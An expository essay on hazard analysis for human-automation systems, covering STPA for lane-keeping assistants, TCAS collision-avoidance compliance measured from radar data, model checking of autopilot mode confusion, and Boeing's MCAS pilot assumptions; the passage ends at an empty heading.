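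The analysts then look for unsafe control actions where tasks collide. Monkhouse found 18 for the highway system, eight of them concerning steering. Several describe one task, such as keeping the lane, pushing the wheel while another, such as avoiding an obstacle, is also pushing it. Applied to the lane-keeping assistant, the scenarios behind them suggest hazards like these:

- The driver and the assistant both steer away from the edge of the road, and together they turn the car too far. Either correction would have been right without the other.
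- The driver nudges the wheel by accident. The software treats this as a decision to take over and stops steering, but the driver does not know that it has stopped.
- The driver begins to steer around an obstacle, feels the assistant resisting and stops.

The first is the hardest to find when the model places the driver at the top. Both controllers are doing what their own entries in the table require, so an analyst who checks one command at a time could approve each. The second leads directly to a requirement. Monkhouse suggests specifying how hard and for how long a driver must turn the wheel to cancel the system, and making it obvious at all times whether the system is steering.

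Ordinary STPA notation can also express all of this. The lane-keeping table in the model-first case already included a driver who fails to steer against the assistant, because its diagram connected the driver directly to the wheel. The rules also allow analysts to add "while the assistant is also steering away from the edge" to an entry. The redrawn diagram therefore mainly changes what analysts are likely to think of, and only a trial can show how much difference that makes.

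Monkhouse compared the method's results with an earlier analysis of lane centring by Becker and colleagues. Monkhouse had noticed that a car might follow old, erased lane markings through roadworks, and found nothing comparable in the earlier study. But Becker and colleagues had deliberately considered only malfunctioning electronics, and had analysed lane centring as a general function rather than as part of a particular product. Monkhouse acknowledges that personal experience might explain the roadworks finding, and that the comparison could not settle whether the method finds hazards that others miss.

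Monkhouse's new diagram also merges elements, so it could not explicitly show the messages that coordinate steering, braking and the distribution of power between the wheels, all of which can turn a car. Becker and colleagues had shown these messages in a diagram with more than 20 commands, which had enough detail to explain how a car could become unstable. Yet they did not list loss of vehicle stability as a hazard, which Monkhouse calls a critical omission.

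Monkhouse's own table contains a smaller example. For steering, it treats "too late" and "stopped too soon" as equivalent to not steering at all. This shortens the analysis, but a driver who gives up halfway through a manoeuvre is in a different position from one who never began it. The scenario in which the driver stops because the assistant resists did turn up later, but from the questions about causes rather than from the table.

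Engineers at Oxbotica, a company that develops self-driving software, liked that the analysis kept the person inside the control loop throughout. But when several of them filled in the table of responsibilities for their own system, their answers differed. Monkhouse could not tell whether the method caused the differences or the engineers knew different things about the system. In either case, it seems useful to discover a disagreement about who is responsible for safety before a car is on the road.

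### Combinations of commands

Andrew Kopeikin, a doctoral student of Leveson's at MIT, addressed the same weakness more generally in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), which extends STPA to teams of people, machines or both. Analysts examine combinations of control actions as well as single ones, and look for four kinds of problem with authority. On the road, a gap in authority would mean that nobody is steering, and an overlap would mean that the driver and the assistant are both steering. A transfer can go wrong when the assistant hands over to a driver who is not ready. In a mismatch, the driver and the assistant operate on different assumptions about who is in charge.

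The price is a much longer list. Suppose the driver and the assistant can each steer left, steer right and brake. Ordinary STPA checks each action by each controller for the four types of unsafe control action, which makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 entries. For combinations, each of the six possible actions is either given or withheld, which makes 2⁶ = 64. In general, n controllers with m actions each produce 4nm single entries and 2 to the power nm combinations:

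| Controllers | Actions each | Single-action entries | Give-or-withhold combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 24 | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 512 |

Kopeikin and colleagues set out the 16 combinations in the first row, and the other rows follow by the same rule. For two controllers with two actions, they list eight more cases for the order in which the controllers start and stop, such as one starting before the other has finished.

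Analysts can immediately reduce the 64 combinations to 36, because neither controller can steer left and right at the same time. Many of the 36 will be harmless, but analysts still have to consider each one in every relevant context. Adding a third controller makes the work unmanageable by hand.

Kopeikin therefore uses an algorithm that limits the combinations through abstraction and automates part of the search. Suppose a team first asked only whether anybody was steering left, steering right or braking. The team would have eight combinations to consider instead of 64, but it would no longer distinguish "the driver steers left" from "the driver and the assistant both steer left", so it would miss the hazard of the car turning too far when both steer. This abstraction is safe only if the team later separates the cases in which the number of controllers matters.

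In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, Kopeikin's method found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. However, as with Toda and colleagues' railway crossing, a second search by any method might have found something new. The kind of thing the method looks for is a stronger argument for using it. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found that systems not yet in service had more complicated forms of collaboration than those already flying. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that designers intend to build the arrangements that are hardest to analyze as a list of single commands.

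### Organisations as control hierarchies

Control structures often extend beyond the machine to managers and regulators, and some critics think the notation is least suitable there. Lintern and Kugler (2017), in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, object that Leveson's hierarchy makes exchanges between levels of an organisation look formal and rational. They argue that this leaves out the thinking that keeps dangerous work safe, which they call mindfulness, following the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. Mindful people stay alert to small changes, worry about what could fail and defer to whoever knows most, even if that person is junior.

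One of their examples is the 1996 merger of two American railways, Union Pacific and Southern Pacific. Managers imposed new operating procedures without understanding the details of the work, which disrupted operations and appears to have led to several accidents. A control diagram would have shown the managers' instructions reaching the intended people. If a diagram shows only whether instructions arrive, it looks the same whether or not the managers understand the work.

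Lintern and Kugler also argue that a rule can close one gap and open another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted strong locks to cockpit doors. In March 2015, a pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the other pilot out and crashed the aircraft. This is a good example of merging, because "someone outside wants to come in and someone inside refuses" describes both a safe state, with the attacker outside, and a hazardous one, with the attacker inside. It is less convincing as an objection to hierarchical control, since an STPA team could have asked when locking the door would be unsafe. To find this hazard, the team would have had to imagine a pilot as the attacker, which no notation could have done for them.

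Part of the criticism misreads the diagram, because an arrow does not mean that anyone will obey, as Leveson and Thomas insist. The analysis could represent the managers' ignorance as a poor process model, caused by missing feedback from the people doing the work. Lintern and Kugler also say that Leveson resolves hazards by enforcing procedures. That description is too narrow, because interlocks and design changes also enforce constraints.

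The point about deferring to expertise still holds despite this reply. If a junior engineer recognises a strange noise and takes charge for ten minutes, a diagram with fixed ranks cannot show that authority has moved. Kopeikin and colleagues add nine features of teamwork to the control structure, including changing hierarchies and changing authority, so researchers in Leveson's own group evidently saw a need to represent such changes. With these additions, an analyst can draw the junior engineer taking charge, but would need to watch the senior staff to find out whether they would allow it.

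Lintern and Kugler recommend keeping the hierarchy, combining it with mindfulness, and using fewer rules where the work is less predictable. They say that Leveson's form of analysis, done by competent people, would almost certainly have revealed the organisational problems behind the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster.

### What investigators look for

Observers can choose the wrong abstraction even when they start from events that really happened. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) found this in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, which examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual has to rest on assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several causes and weakened defences line up to produce an accident. They generally directed investigators towards people, technology,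 organisation and information. The causes that investigators found reflected the model, and then typically became the list of things to fix.

An investigator with such a manual would look for what was wrong with the lane-keeping assistant, the driver or the carmaker's management. The investigator would find it difficult to report that the camera and motor had worked properly and the driver had acted sensibly. The same principle applies to FRAM, which was developed by Hollnagel, who co-wrote the study. Analysts who look for ordinary variations will find them, and the infusion team decided in advance to leave out the usual failure modes.

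The researchers studied the instructions in investigation manuals, which are weaker evidence than observing investigations would have been. Good investigators may ignore the manual, but they still have to stop tracing causes somewhere. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, point out that the choice of where to stop is arbitrary and depends largely on assumptions that investigators often do not state. One investigator may stop at the driver who failed to signal, and another at the engineer who relied on the indicator.

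A field researcher makes similar choices when deciding what to record. A researcher who notes only each line crossing and whether the indicator was on treats drifting and passing a cyclist as the same event, just as the engineers did. But the researcher is watching a real road, and may notice the cyclist even if the notebook has no column for one. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* gives an example of observation helping a model in this way. Observations from missions with several drones revealed unclear roles and conflicting intentions between operators and autonomous agents, which the analysts examined using an extension of STPA designed for coordination.

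Observers can keep that advantage by saving the raw data. Someone who thinks of cyclists a year later can go back and count them on video of the journey, but not from notes that list only "crossed line, no indicator".

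## One system seen both ways: collision warnings in airliners

Nancy Leveson has analysed the collision warning system in airliners using a model of its control loops. Researchers at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, have used radar recordings to find out what pilots do when the system tells them to climb or descend. Each approach revealed problems that the other would probably have missed.

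### How TCAS divides control

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for keeping aircraft apart. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) traces the idea to the 1950s, but the US Congress made the system compulsory only after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

TCAS picks up signals from nearby aircraft's transponders, radio devices that report altitude, and estimates how soon each aircraft will be at its closest. It uses time rather than distance because a fast jet five miles away is more urgent than a slow light aircraft at the same distance. A traffic advisory helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and warns them that they may soon have to act. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that they don't send both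 aircraft the same way.

TCAS usually only computes the manoeuvre, and the pilot flies it. A controller on the ground may be giving the pilot a different instruction at the same time. TCAS works independently of ground equipment, so the controller's instructions don't affect the manoeuvre it computes.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes an ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 flying towards each other at about 7,000 feet, in conditions that required the pilots to fly by instruments. The controller was busy with another conflict and did not tell the 737's pilot to descend until the aircraft were less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, TCAS issued the ATR's pilot an advisory to descend, which he followed. Because TCAS coordinates the advisories for the two aircraft, the 737's pilot received one that contradicted the controller's instruction.

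### Unsafe control actions for three controllers

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied an early version of STPA to TCAS. She named six hazards, including interference with ground radar and a manoeuvre into the ground, but analysed only one, in which TCAS causes or contributes to two aircraft coming closer than the minimum separation. She listed unsafe control actions for the software and the pilot. The same questions give a list for the air traffic controller:

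| How the command is unsafe | TCAS software | Pilot | Air traffic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Gives no advisory when two aircraft are on course for a near collision | Does not manoeuvre to avoid the other aircraft | Does not tell either aircraft to change course or altitude |
| Given | Gives an advisory that brings the aircraft closer together | Causes a near collision that would not otherwise have happened | Tells the pilot to descend during an advisory to climb |
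| Too late | Gives the advisory when the pilot no longer has time to act on it | Starts the right manoeuvre too late | Gives an instruction just before TCAS gives the opposite one |
| Stopped too soon | Withdraws the advisory before the danger has passed | Stops climbing or descending before the danger has passed | Sends the aircraft back to its old altitude before the danger has passed |

The control structure shows that TCAS and the controller both send commands to the pilot, but the controller has no direct information about what TCAS has advised. According to Leveson, the designers knew this might cause problems but decided, for technical reasons, not to send the advisory to the controller.

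One solution is a rule that pilots must always follow TCAS. Leveson points out that the rule creates another unsafe control action to analyse, in which the pilot follows the controller instead. This happened over Lake Constance in 2002, when the crew of a Tupolev followed the controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The crew of a DHL cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing everyone on board both.

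The research organisation MITRE had already produced a TCAS fault tree with nearly 300 boxes for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Leveson reports that it did not include the factors in this collision. She concedes that she knew about the accident when she did her own analysis, so the comparison does little to show whether STPA would have found the conflict beforehand.

Leveson's analysis also includes a less dramatic example that does not come from a famous accident. TCAS gave no resolution advisories below 500 feet, to avoid interfering with landings, and its logic depended on the crew switching it on while the aircraft was on the ground. If a pilot restarted it in the air and its software set the altitude to zero until the altimeter supplied a reading, TCAS would give no resolution advisories during that time, although the pilot might think it was working. Her remedy is to start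 every such variable at "unknown". Observers would probably never see this combination, as with the old tracks in the missile defence system.

### The assumed pilot response

For TCAS to choose a suitable manoeuvre, its designers must assume how the pilot will fly it. International standards assume that the pilot begins to respond within 5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g. For an ordinary advisory to climb or descend, the aircraft should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

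For an aircraft in level flight, a little algebra shows what a slow response costs. Let *v* be the required vertical speed, *a* the acceleration, *d* the pilot's delay and *t* the time since the advisory. Once the aircraft has reached the required speed, its change in height is:

*h* = *v* × (*t* − *d* − *v*/2*a*)

Here *v* is 25 feet per second and *a* is about 8 feet per second squared, so *v*/2*a* is about 1.6 seconds. After 25 seconds the results are:

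| Pilot's delay | Time spent accelerating | Time at full vertical speed | Change in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 16.9 seconds | About 460 feet |
| 12 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 9.9 seconds | About 285 feet |

Each extra second a pilot takes to respond reduces the vertical separation by 25 feet. If both aircraft have advisories and both pilots take 12 seconds instead of 5, the aircraft end up about 350 feet closer in height.

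This gives the analyst a number to put in the "too late" row. For example, if an aircraft had to move 400 feet in those 25 seconds, its pilot would have to start within about 7.4 seconds. Leveson calls for a human factors analysis to determine how much time pilots need. That time can't be calculated from the equation because it depends on what pilots do.

### Nine million flight hours of radar

Observing resolution advisories from the cockpit would be slow because they are rare. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 initial resolution advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year, or an observer who flies the same hours in the spare cockpit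 seat, would see one roughly every ten years.

The researchers could use radar because an aircraft's transponder sends details of each advisory to the ground. They excluded advisories lasting less than 8 seconds, which left 1,176. They could not assess the 144 that only ruled out certain vertical speeds, because the messages did not include the limits.

In an article about the first edition of the study, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, reported that pilots had followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases the aircraft had responded too weakly or was going the opposite way. These results came from what the later report calls Method A, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed required. After experts raised concerns about it, the researchers added Method B, which allows for the pilot's reaction time and for the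 aircraft's motion when the advisory began. Applied to much the same recordings, the two methods give very different pictures:

| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

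Opposite responses carry the greatest risk. The fall from 34% to 1% is easiest to explain with an aircraft that is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. Under the standard's assumed response, the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then reduces the climb by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A counts this as opposite because the aircraft should not be climbing. Method B counts it as following because the pilot could not have reduced the climb any faster within the assumed limits. The aircraft is level less than two seconds later, so at the 12-second check Method A also counts the advisory as followed.

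Drozdowski and Michalski reported that in about 40% of advisories to level off, pilots had increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. Method A does not establish that, since it never compares the vertical speed with the speed before the advisory. The international federations of pilots and controllers likewise warned in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34% had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Many of those pilots were probably levelling off, though some did so slowly. Michalski and Drozdowski now think that Method A may overcount opposite responses, but they say that confirming this would require data recorded on board, which airlines rarely share.

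Radar also updates every 4 seconds, so a pilot may have had up to 4 seconds longer than the analysis assumes, which would make the results look better than they should. But the tracking software smooths aircraft movements and can lag behind a real change in vertical speed, which would make the results look worse. The 12-second results also leave out advisories that had already ended.

With both methods, the researchers found that pilots followed at most about a third of advisories to climb or descend. Under Method B, compliance was lowest for aircraft in level flight, the case in the equation above. Pilots followed 2 of 38 such advisories, and in 24 the radar showed no measurable response after 8 seconds. Earlier radar estimates for climb and descend advisories were higher, from 41% to about 60%, but may have been based on a different definition of following.

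### Late pilots and pilots who do nothing

Engineers who simulate collisions can replace the standard pilot with a response model, which assigns each simulated pilot a delay and strength of response as often as they occur in recordings. The radar results suggest that such a model should do more than make every pilot slower. Under Method B, 35 pilots had not responded to a climb advisory after 8 seconds. For 13 of them, the advisory ended before the next check, at 12 seconds. None of the other 22 had begun to comply by then, and two were going the wrong way.

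Suppose that a quarter of pilots do nothing and the rest respond exactly as the standard assumes. After 25 seconds, aircraft that started in level flight have moved an average of about 345 feet vertically. A model in which every pilot waits 9.6 seconds before responding gives the same average, but in that model every aircraft moves about 345 feet. In the first case, a quarter of the aircraft stay level, and those are the most likely to collide. The average combines safe and hazardous cases, as an overly coarse control diagram does.

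The recordings also give some evidence of how pilots' responses affected the height difference between aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. By Method A, the average height difference as the aircraft passed was 407 feet when pilots followed an advisory to descend (four cases), 295 feet when they responded weakly (twelve cases) and 60 feet when they did the opposite (two cases). The samples are small, but the averages are in the expected order. In one case where the pilot did not follow an advisory to climb, the difference was 24 feet.

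When TCAS told climbing aircraft to level off, the order was reversed, with an average of 872 feet between the aircraft after "opposite" responses and 615 feet after responses that followed the advisory. The researchers attribute this to most of the "opposite" pilots levelling off late, and to controllers having generally assigned the two aircraft altitudes 1,000 feet apart anyway. Without this explanation, someone who judged behaviour only by its outcome might conclude that pilots should ignore these advisories.

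### From "Adjust Vertical Speed" to "Level Off"

Observation had already changed the design of TCAS by then. Version 7.0, which became compulsory in Europe in 2000, had an advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", that didn't specify whether to increase or reduce the speed. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists several safety problems in version 7.0, including pilots unintentionally doing the opposite of what this advisory required and aircraft going past their assigned altitude.

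In version 7.1, designers replaced the words with "Level off, level off". A Federal Aviation Administration booklet on SKYbrary explains that the new wording makes it clearer that the pilot has to reduce vertical speed. Version 7.1 became compulsory for most large aircraft in Europe in December 2015.

A model-first analyst could have found this flaw on paper by asking how a pilot might hear the advisory and still take the wrong control action. But the old wording reached airliners, and pilots' behaviour exposed the problem.

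How well the new wording appears to have worked depends on how researchers count opposite responses. In the later radar study, which assumes that every aircraft had version 7.1, researchers counted 315 opposite responses to 759 advisories to level off using Method A, but only one using Method B. I find Method B more convincing here because the old problem was pilots changing their vertical speed in the wrong direction, which Method A does not measure. However, nobody seems to have applied Method B to advisories with the old wording, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

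Some engineers would go further and automate the manoeuvre. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research partnership, notes that pilots often don't follow exactly the response assumed in TCAS's design. It proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot, extending an Airbus function to all aircraft with TCAS. In 2004 Leveson considered automation as a way to prevent pilots from ending the manoeuvre too soon, but warned that it complicates the software and replaces a possible unsafe action by the pilot with one by the software. The radar study strengthens the case for automation, but the new control loop would need its own analysis before anyone flew with it.

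### Reasons that radar does not record

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to follow advisories. Radar data, assessed using Method B, show that airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business-jet crews 40%. The data do not show whether the difference is due to training, equipment or the kind of flying.

Pilots may sometimes have a sensible reason for responding late. About two thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically issued when the aircraft was quickly approaching its assigned altitude. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute towards an assigned altitude 200 feet above it, with another aircraft 1,000 feet above that. At that rate, it would reach the other aircraft's altitude in 34 seconds. The pilot knows that the climb will end in 200 feet, but TCAS does not take the controller's instruction into account. Michalski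 and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often put off responding until they reach the assigned altitude. This habit would explain many late responses, but it is dangerous if the pilot or the controller has made a mistake about the altitude.

Pilots could also learn from unnecessary warnings to respond more slowly. In the United States, Olszta and Olson analysed 36,689 TCAS advisories from five busy terminal areas to estimate what proportion warned crews about aircraft that were safely separated under normal rules. Even a good estimate would not show whether unnecessary warnings made pilots slower to respond to necessary ones.

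Another popular explanation is that pilots ignore advisories at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots also failed to follow advisories at high altitude, where it is harder to see the other aircraft in time. This counts against sight as a complete explanation, but researchers can't tell from radar what a pilot saw in a particular case. They need interviews or cockpit recordings for that. They could also stage the same conflict for many crews in a flight simulator and question them afterwards, although pilots expect trouble more in a simulator than on a normal flight.

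Radar did reveal a problem unrelated to responses. In 14 days of recordings, 696 of 122,068 airline flights spent at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. A crew may not notice, because other aircraft still appear on the display. The researchers believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, though a technical fault is more likely when the same aircraft reported this setting for days. Another 1,715 flights had TCAS out of service, switched off or not installed. Without any data, an analyst could include "the pilot wrongly believes that resolution advisories are available" in a loss scenario, but would have to guess how often it happened.

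Radar messages already give the ground the information that Leveson says was missing from the controller's process model. Displaying it to the controller would not remove the conflict, because a message can arrive up to 4 seconds late, and by then the controller could already have given the opposite instruction.

### Collisions are too rare to count

Radar recordings contain many poor responses but hardly any collisions. By the rule of three used in statistics, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

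The rule follows from a short calculation. If the event has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with seeing nothing, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

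By Method B, none of the 406 advisories to stop climbing led to an opposite response. Under the rule, the true rate is therefore probably below 3/406, or about 0.7%, if the method classifies responses correctly and these cases are typical.

The rule of three gives a nearly useless answer about collisions. Michalski and Drozdowski report none in their nine million flight hours, which puts the rate below about one in three million hours. At that rate, an airspace with nine million flight hours a year could still have three collisions a year, which nobody would call safe. To show that collisions happen less than once in a billion flight hours, researchers would need three billion hours without one, or more than 300 years of recordings at nine million hours a year. The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same, but it won't, because Europe approved a successor to TCAS with different logic,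 ACAS Xa, in March 2025.

Engineers therefore have to estimate collision risk from a model, with observed pilot responses as one input. Even with perfect data on how long pilots take to respond, the estimate can leave out a hazard. If the simulated pilots receive instructions only from TCAS, the estimate will not include the risk that a controller tells one of them to do the opposite.

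## Finding hazards before a system is in use

Researchers could measure how pilots respond to TCAS because airliners had carried it for years. An analyst studying a new system has no recordings of people using it. Watching how people do the job today is only a partial substitute, because the new system will change the job.

### The envisioned world problem

David Woods and Sidney Dekker named this the envisioned world problem in 2000. They asked how studies of current work can guide a design when the design will change the work, what it takes to be an expert and the ways things go wrong. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, list the four difficulties that Woods and Dekker saw:

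- People have several different pictures of how the change will affect the work.
- These pictures can lose touch with the research evidence, or even contradict it.
- Each picture is vague about much of what the future work will involve.
- Advocates of the design are too confident that it will have the effects they predict and no others.

Some observations made before a system is in use still apply afterwards. Before any car had a lane-keeping assistant, a researcher in the passenger seat could have seen drivers cross the white line to pass cyclists, and the road, the line and the cyclists would still be there once the assistant was introduced. But the researcher could not have seen a driver push against the assistant's motor, or pay less attention to the lane because the assistant was on.

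Miller and Feigh recommend starting with the future work and its limits before choosing the technology. They design tools for human spaceflight, where a radio signal takes at least four minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, regardless of the software astronauts use. They identify such limits with cognitive work analysis, then prototype both the future work and the tool.

Miller and Feigh argue that when engineers build the technology first, people invent workarounds or refuse to use it. For example, air traffic controllers rejected electronic versions of the paper strips they use to track flights, and one automated air traffic control system never entered service after 14 years and $5 billion. These failures show that the people who paid for the systems misunderstood the work. A list of failures cannot show how often building the technology first works well.

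### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Model-first analysts can try to predict where a person's expectations will differ from what the automation does. One test case comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described the case, and Rushby (2002) analysed it by computer in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

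The MD-88's autopilot has several pitch modes, which determine how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a chosen rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen speed, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot can separately arm "altitude capture", which makes the climb end at a selected altitude. As the aircraft approaches that altitude, the autopilot automatically disarms altitude capture and switches to a fourth pitch mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly.

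In the simulator, the captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and set that altitude, which armed capture. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain selected airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to levelling off and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to request a climb of about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing to limit the climb. As the aircraft passed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

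Capture had armed and then disarmed. The only sign that it had disarmed was that a small display window changed from "ALT" to blank.

### Two state machines

Rushby calls this kind of event a mode confusion, meaning that the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. To find mode confusions, he describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model (what the pilot expects the autopilot to do) as state machines. A state machine is a list of states, with rules for how each event changes one state into another. A program called a model checker then tries every sequence of events and looks for one after which the two machines no longer match.

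Rushby's autopilot has two variables: the pitch mode, with four possible values, and whether capture is armed. The pilot's mental model has only one, whether the pilot expects the climb to stop at the selected altitude. In this model, once the pilot arms capture, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot disarms it.

The two machines agree when the following condition holds:

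*pilot expects a limit* = (*capture is armed* or *autopilot is levelling off*)

The model checker found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a limit? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
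| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This is essentially what happened to the captain. Leveson and Palmer had already found the flaw by hand, using a list of design features that tend to confuse operators, including mode changes the operator did not command. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude.

Rushby made that change in his model and ran the search again. This time it found that a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" during the climb would disarm capture without expecting to. After he fixed that, the search found that if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel the capture when the autopilot was already levelling off, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button while it was levelling off, and the search then found no disagreement.

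The final design has only seven reachable states. Capture can be armed or not in each of the three ordinary pitch modes, which gives six states. In the seventh, the autopilot is levelling off and capture is armed.

### How much of this is prediction

Rushby knew about the captain's surprise before he built the model, so finding it again shows only that the method can represent such a case. The two later surprises are better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer's manual analysis had not reported them. But they occur in designs that nobody had flown, and Rushby says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot. No pilot has confirmed that either of the two would be surprising.

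The results also depend on the mental model. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) prefer a generic model, taken from training material or from a requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle", because they want to test the design rather than one pilot. They say psychologists can work out an individual pilot's mental model through observation and questionnaires.

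Training material describes work-as-imagined, and reasonable people can read it differently. In the 1999 paper's simplified diagram, a pilot who presses "altitude hold" stops expecting a capture. In the 2002 model, the pilot expects capture to stay armed. The "altitude hold" surprise therefore exists under only one of these mental models. An analyst would have to ask pilots which model is closer to what they expect.

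Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes forgets whether capture is armed but checks an indicator light before each action. The search found no surprises after the pilot's actions. But in the model, the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step. In the simulator, the display changed a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel, so a captain who had checked it half a second earlier would have seen that capture was armed. A light alone would not have helped, but Rushby's repaired autopilot would have made this delay harmless.

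He presents the method as an addition to experiments with pilots. A test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than the seven-state model does, but can fly only a few of the possible sequences. The model checker covers all of them, but only for a very simple model of a pilot that leaves out fatigue and simultaneous alarms.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high,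 MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board then examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. According to the board's report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which drew on preliminary accident reports, Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't and rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are.

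Boeing based the rating partly on four assumptions about pilots, which it used for all its models and which were consistent with the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules and guidance. The recordings from the two accident flights, and from the flight before the first accident, look rather different:

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure. | The crew on the earlier flight noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself only after several movements. |
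| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength. | After apparently cutting off the electric trim, the Ethiopian Airlines crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. |
| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force on the controls. | The Ethiopian captain only partly reversed the first movement. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20, but did not fully counter the last few. |
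| Pilots follow the emergency procedure they have memorised. | Neither accident crew began the procedure at the first movement. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the cutout switches later, then switched the trim back on. |

Boeing had also tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate a fault that would activate MCAS. On the real flights, a false angle-of-attack reading activated it. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column and made the two sides of the cockpit show different airspeeds and altitudes, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

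The simulator test therefore did not distinguish between a stabilizer malfunctioning alone and one malfunctioning amid several other warnings. Boeing observed pilots, but its model of the hazard determined what they faced. An engineer could have traced a false sensor reading through the aircraft's systems and listed the warnings it would set off, but learning how pilots would respond to those warnings required observing pilots.

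The danger of confusing alerts was known before 2018. The NTSB cites 1996 FAA research that found secondary warnings could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. It also compares the accidents with the 2009 loss of Air France 447, in which a succession of messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed sensors. A slide based on a Boeing document about MCAS, submitted to a US House of Representatives hearing, was labelled "10 seconds catastrophic", which suggests that somebody at Boeing had considered how dangerous a slow response could be.

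### Rules and guidance since the accidents

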